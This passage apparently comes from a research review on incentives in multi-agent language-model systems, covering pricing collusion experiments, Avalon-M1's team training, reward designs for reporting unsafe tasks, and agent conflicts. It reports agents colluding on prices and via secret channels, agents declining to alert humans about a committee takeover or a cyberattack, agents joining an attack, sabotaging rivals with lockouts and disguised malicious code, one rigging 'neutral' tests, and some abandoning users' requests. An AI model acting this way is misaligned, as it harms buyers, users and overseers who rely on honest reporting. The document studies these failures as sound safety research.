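Sellers can also keep prices high when each pursues only its own profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own firm's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. The agents couldn't communicate, but each saw the other's past prices.

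Prices nevertheless settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above it they settled. When the instructions included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, the firms' total profit came close to what a monopolist owning both would earn. When the instructions included a statement that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above that level. The August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

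The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues restarted finished runs from an early period after replacing one agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. That agent then set substantially higher prices.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. Competing sellers would charge about $1.47 and a monopolist about $1.93. Prices averaged $1.73 under the first set of instructions and $1.40, slightly below the competitive level, under the second. So separate goals don't always lead to high prices, and the result depends on the model as well as the wording of the instructions.

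Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a similar market with three to eight sellers. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message one another privately, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

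The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also charge matching prices if they were competing. Anthropic's account leaves out how far the matched prices were above cost. Agents may also coordinate through messages that people can't see, and *Colosseum* (2026) found that most of the models it tested tended to collude when they had a secret channel.

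### High prices without a threat

None of these experiments trained the agents on the market, so they show how existing models behave when each has its own goal, but not what agents learn from separate rewards. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) did train agents on the market. They also tested whether the sellers were enforcing the high prices, meaning that a seller who undercut the other would end up worse off.

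In Tran and Yu's test, a program copies a running market and forces one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period. Comparing the copy with the original shows how the other seller reacts. Even a seller seeking only current profit would match part of the cut, so Tran and Yu count the reaction as enforcement only if it is stronger than that and the cut is unprofitable.

Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, was trained to maximise its own profit against different rivals, then paired with a copy of itself. The table gives one run for each rival. On the price scale, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

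| Rival during training | Price | Share of a 10% cut that it follows | Does undercutting it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0% | No clear effect |
| A tit-for-tat program that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0% | Yes |
| A program that undercuts it | 1.16 | 100% | No |

Self-play with separate rewards led to prices close to the competitive level. The model learned to add a fixed amount to its cost and ignore its partner. The model trained against the tit-for-tat program learned that price cuts are unprofitable. Two copies of that model keep charging monopoly prices, although neither would punish the other for a cut. The model trained against an undercutting rival learned to match price cuts, which makes undercutting unprofitable, but this happened in only four of the nine runs.

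The last two results are equally bad for buyers, but a new seller could profitably undercut the first pair and not the second, which matters to anyone trying to lower prices. This difference also affects how to interpret Fish and colleagues' results. Of the nine untrained pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested, only one punished price cuts, and most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. An agent's fear of retaliation may therefore keep prices high even when its rival would not retaliate.

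With a separate reward, the harm to outsiders depends on the training partner. Piche and colleagues wanted agents to reciprocate, as in tit-for-tat, because this makes them harder to exploit, but reciprocity between sellers can also sustain a cartel. Their games had no buyers, so they don't show whether Advantage Alignment would teach sellers to keep prices high.

### What a collective reward taught Avalon-M1

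The most detailed evidence on how a joint reward affects behaviour towards outsiders comes from Avalon-M1, the team-trained model that Zarov and colleagues described in November 2026. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. The agents share files, send direct messages and post on a message board.

Every agent gets the same undivided advantage, based on the team's total reward on a task. A time limit, which rises from two hours to just over five during training, encourages agents to work in parallel. Teams also lose points for hiring fewer specialists than their budget allows. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

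Agents became more helpful to their own team. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%, and the share in which someone reviewed a teammate's work rose from 40% to 67%.

This did not make the model more cooperative in general. Zarov and colleagues tested versions from step 50 onwards in games it had not trained on. In a stag hunt, eight agents each chose between a guaranteed 4 tokens and a better prize available only if at least six chose it. The share choosing the better prize fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the agents wrote more often about the safety of the guaranteed tokens, but did not express more self-interest.

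In another game, each agent decided how much of its allowance to put into a common fund. When agents had to trust each other to contribute, contributions rose from 49% at step 50 to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at about half. When agents could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

A third game had two rival teams. Agents could keep their tokens, spend them on their own team, spend them against the other team, or put them into a pool that benefited everyone. Spending against the other team fell from 56% at step 50 to between 10% and 12% near the end, but the pool for everyone never received more than 1%.

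Zarov and colleagues also put the agents in three situations where they could take part in something harmful, refuse, or refuse and tell a human:

| Situation | Took part | Reported it at step 50 | Reported it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents could take control away from a human committee | None | Every run | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Other agents were urging them to join a cyberattack | None | 77% of runs | 20% of runs at step 100, and 0–3% from step 150 |
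| Engineers had to sign a false safety report | At most 1% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190 and 53% at step 200 |

The agents kept refusing throughout. Reporting to humans fell in the first two situations and did not recover. In the third, it fell and then recovered, with no significant change overall. The agents usually still considered reporting. Until step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% to 100% of the cyberattack runs, and this share fell to 70% only at step 200.

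The cyberattack scenario recreates a real incident from July 2026. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) says that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR found no agent that tried to alert a human in the transcripts it reviewed. Those agents were working on separate tasks and had no team reward, so agents can stay silent for reasons other than a team reward.

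It is unclear whether the collective reward caused the decline in Avalon-M1. Zarov and colleagues suggest that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it. However, they lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, so the decline could also come from the long tasks, the time pressure or reinforcement learning in general.

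Avalon-M1 also differs from the conversations a designer might want to simulate, because its agents were colleagues on one job rather than speakers with different values. A buyer and a seller might have more reason to report each other, though perhaps not if they shared a reward for closing the deal.

### Rewarding reports

Casheekar and Tangirala's work shows how a team reward could teach agents not to report unsafe tasks. If a team earns points for finished tasks whether or not they are safe, an agent that reports and stops an unsafe task makes the whole team lose points. The obvious remedy is to check agents at random and penalize those that failed to report.

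Their analysis shows why the fines may have to be larger than one would expect. Suppose one model plays two agents working on an unsafe task worth 1 point to the pair. A report from either agent stops the task. Random checks cost a silent agent 0.75 points on average. The pair's average scores are:

| What the agents do | Value of the task | Fines | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
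| Only one reports | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Both report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair does best if both agents report. But if both have already learned to stay silent and only one starts reporting, the pair loses the 1-point task and saves only 0.75 in fines, so training discourages reporting. If each agent independently stays silent with probability p, the pair's average score is p² − 1.5p, which is lowest at p = 0.75. Training therefore makes agents more silent if they start above 0.75 and teaches them to report if they start below it.

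Removing the trap requires an average fine of more than 1 point per agent, twice what it takes to make reporting the better policy for the pair. With k witnesses who share a policy, the multiple is k instead of two. A smaller average fine would be enough if the checks started before the agents had learned to stay silent, because they would still be below the turning point.

Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent. They counted a run as successful if the agents finished fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of safe ones. When all the agents shared one network and acted independently, none of the 48 runs succeeded. Giving witnesses to the same task separate networks made it easier to learn to report, but only 9 of 48 runs succeeded with the same budget for checks.

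Every check costs money, and someone must be able to verify that the agent knew about the unsafe work and didn't report it. Pressure to report can also make agents stop legitimate work, which is why the test included a condition on safe tasks. Adding a reward for reports would have a similar drawback, since two speakers with a joint reward could collect it by reporting harmless things. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding reports in Avalon-M1's training but have not yet done so.

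### Adding outsiders to the reward

A designer can also include the outsiders' interests in the reward itself. In the market with two sellers, suppose the joint reward is the sellers' total profit plus a fraction v of the buyers' gain:

Q(12 − Q) + v · ½Q²

The best total output is then 12/(2 − v). At v = 0 the sellers make 6 units, as before. At v = 0.5 they make 8, the same as if they competed. At v = 1 they make 12 units and give them away. The total gain is largest there, at 72, but it all goes to the buyers, and no seller would pay for an agent that earns nothing.

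By setting the weight, the designer therefore chooses how much profit to give up. The designer also has to measure the buyers' gain, which is easy in a simulation and hard in a real market. A larger problem is that the reward protects only the outsiders the designer thought to include.

Garra tested a version of this idea by charging sellers for overpricing. The longer and further a seller priced above the competitive level, the more the program deducted from its profit. The agents saw only what was left. The table shows how prices changed under the instructions that had led to higher prices, on the scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly:

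| Change to the market | Price |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| A warning in the instructions that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 |
| Charges for overpricing | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 |

The charges worked better than the warning. However, Garra ran each version only seven times, and the charges depend on knowing the competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

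Penalties also worked better than instructions in a larger experiment. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied Cournot markets in which pairs of language models tended to divide the products between them. A written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. When a program looked for signs of collusion in public market data and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs for each version. This approach requires someone to run the monitoring system, which can punish only what shows up in the data.

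Neither experiment trained the models, so a trained pair might learn to avoid the penalties or hide the signs. Still, both experiments suggest that a designer should count the harm in the score instead of relying on an instruction not to cause it.

### Keeping some opposed incentives

If two sellers' interests are too closely aligned, a designer can keep some competition between them. The simplest way is to give them separate rewards, though this brings back the greed and missed trades that a joint reward avoids. The pricing experiments also show that separate rewards may not be enough on their own.

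Adding competitors can reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three language models that valued future profits reached a mark-up of 36%, four reached 11% and five reached 3%. Pairing language models with a different kind of learning algorithm kept prices near the competitive level, because the two kinds of agent failed to coordinate. But Anthropic found collusion in markets with up to eight sellers, so adding competitors is not a reliable safeguard on its own.

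Adding a third seller had the strongest effect in Garra's experiment, pushing prices below the competitive level even though the third seller set its prices at random. Prices that low could drive real sellers out of business. This approach also requires an actual competitor, which is far harder to provide than a new scoring rule.

Changing partners may not restore competition either. In a small pilot, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) paired copies of GPT-6-Luna as sellers, and three of the five markets became collusive. In those three, replacing one seller with a fresh copy ended the collusion in most later periods. But the new copies started by pricing above the monopoly level, so the buyers were no better off.

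Opposed goals can also lead to open conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the task as getting agents to cooperate while avoiding collusion and conflict. Anthropic assigned three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, shut down one another's work and disguised malicious code as someone else's.

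With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which version ran fastest. The agent writing in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its language. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.
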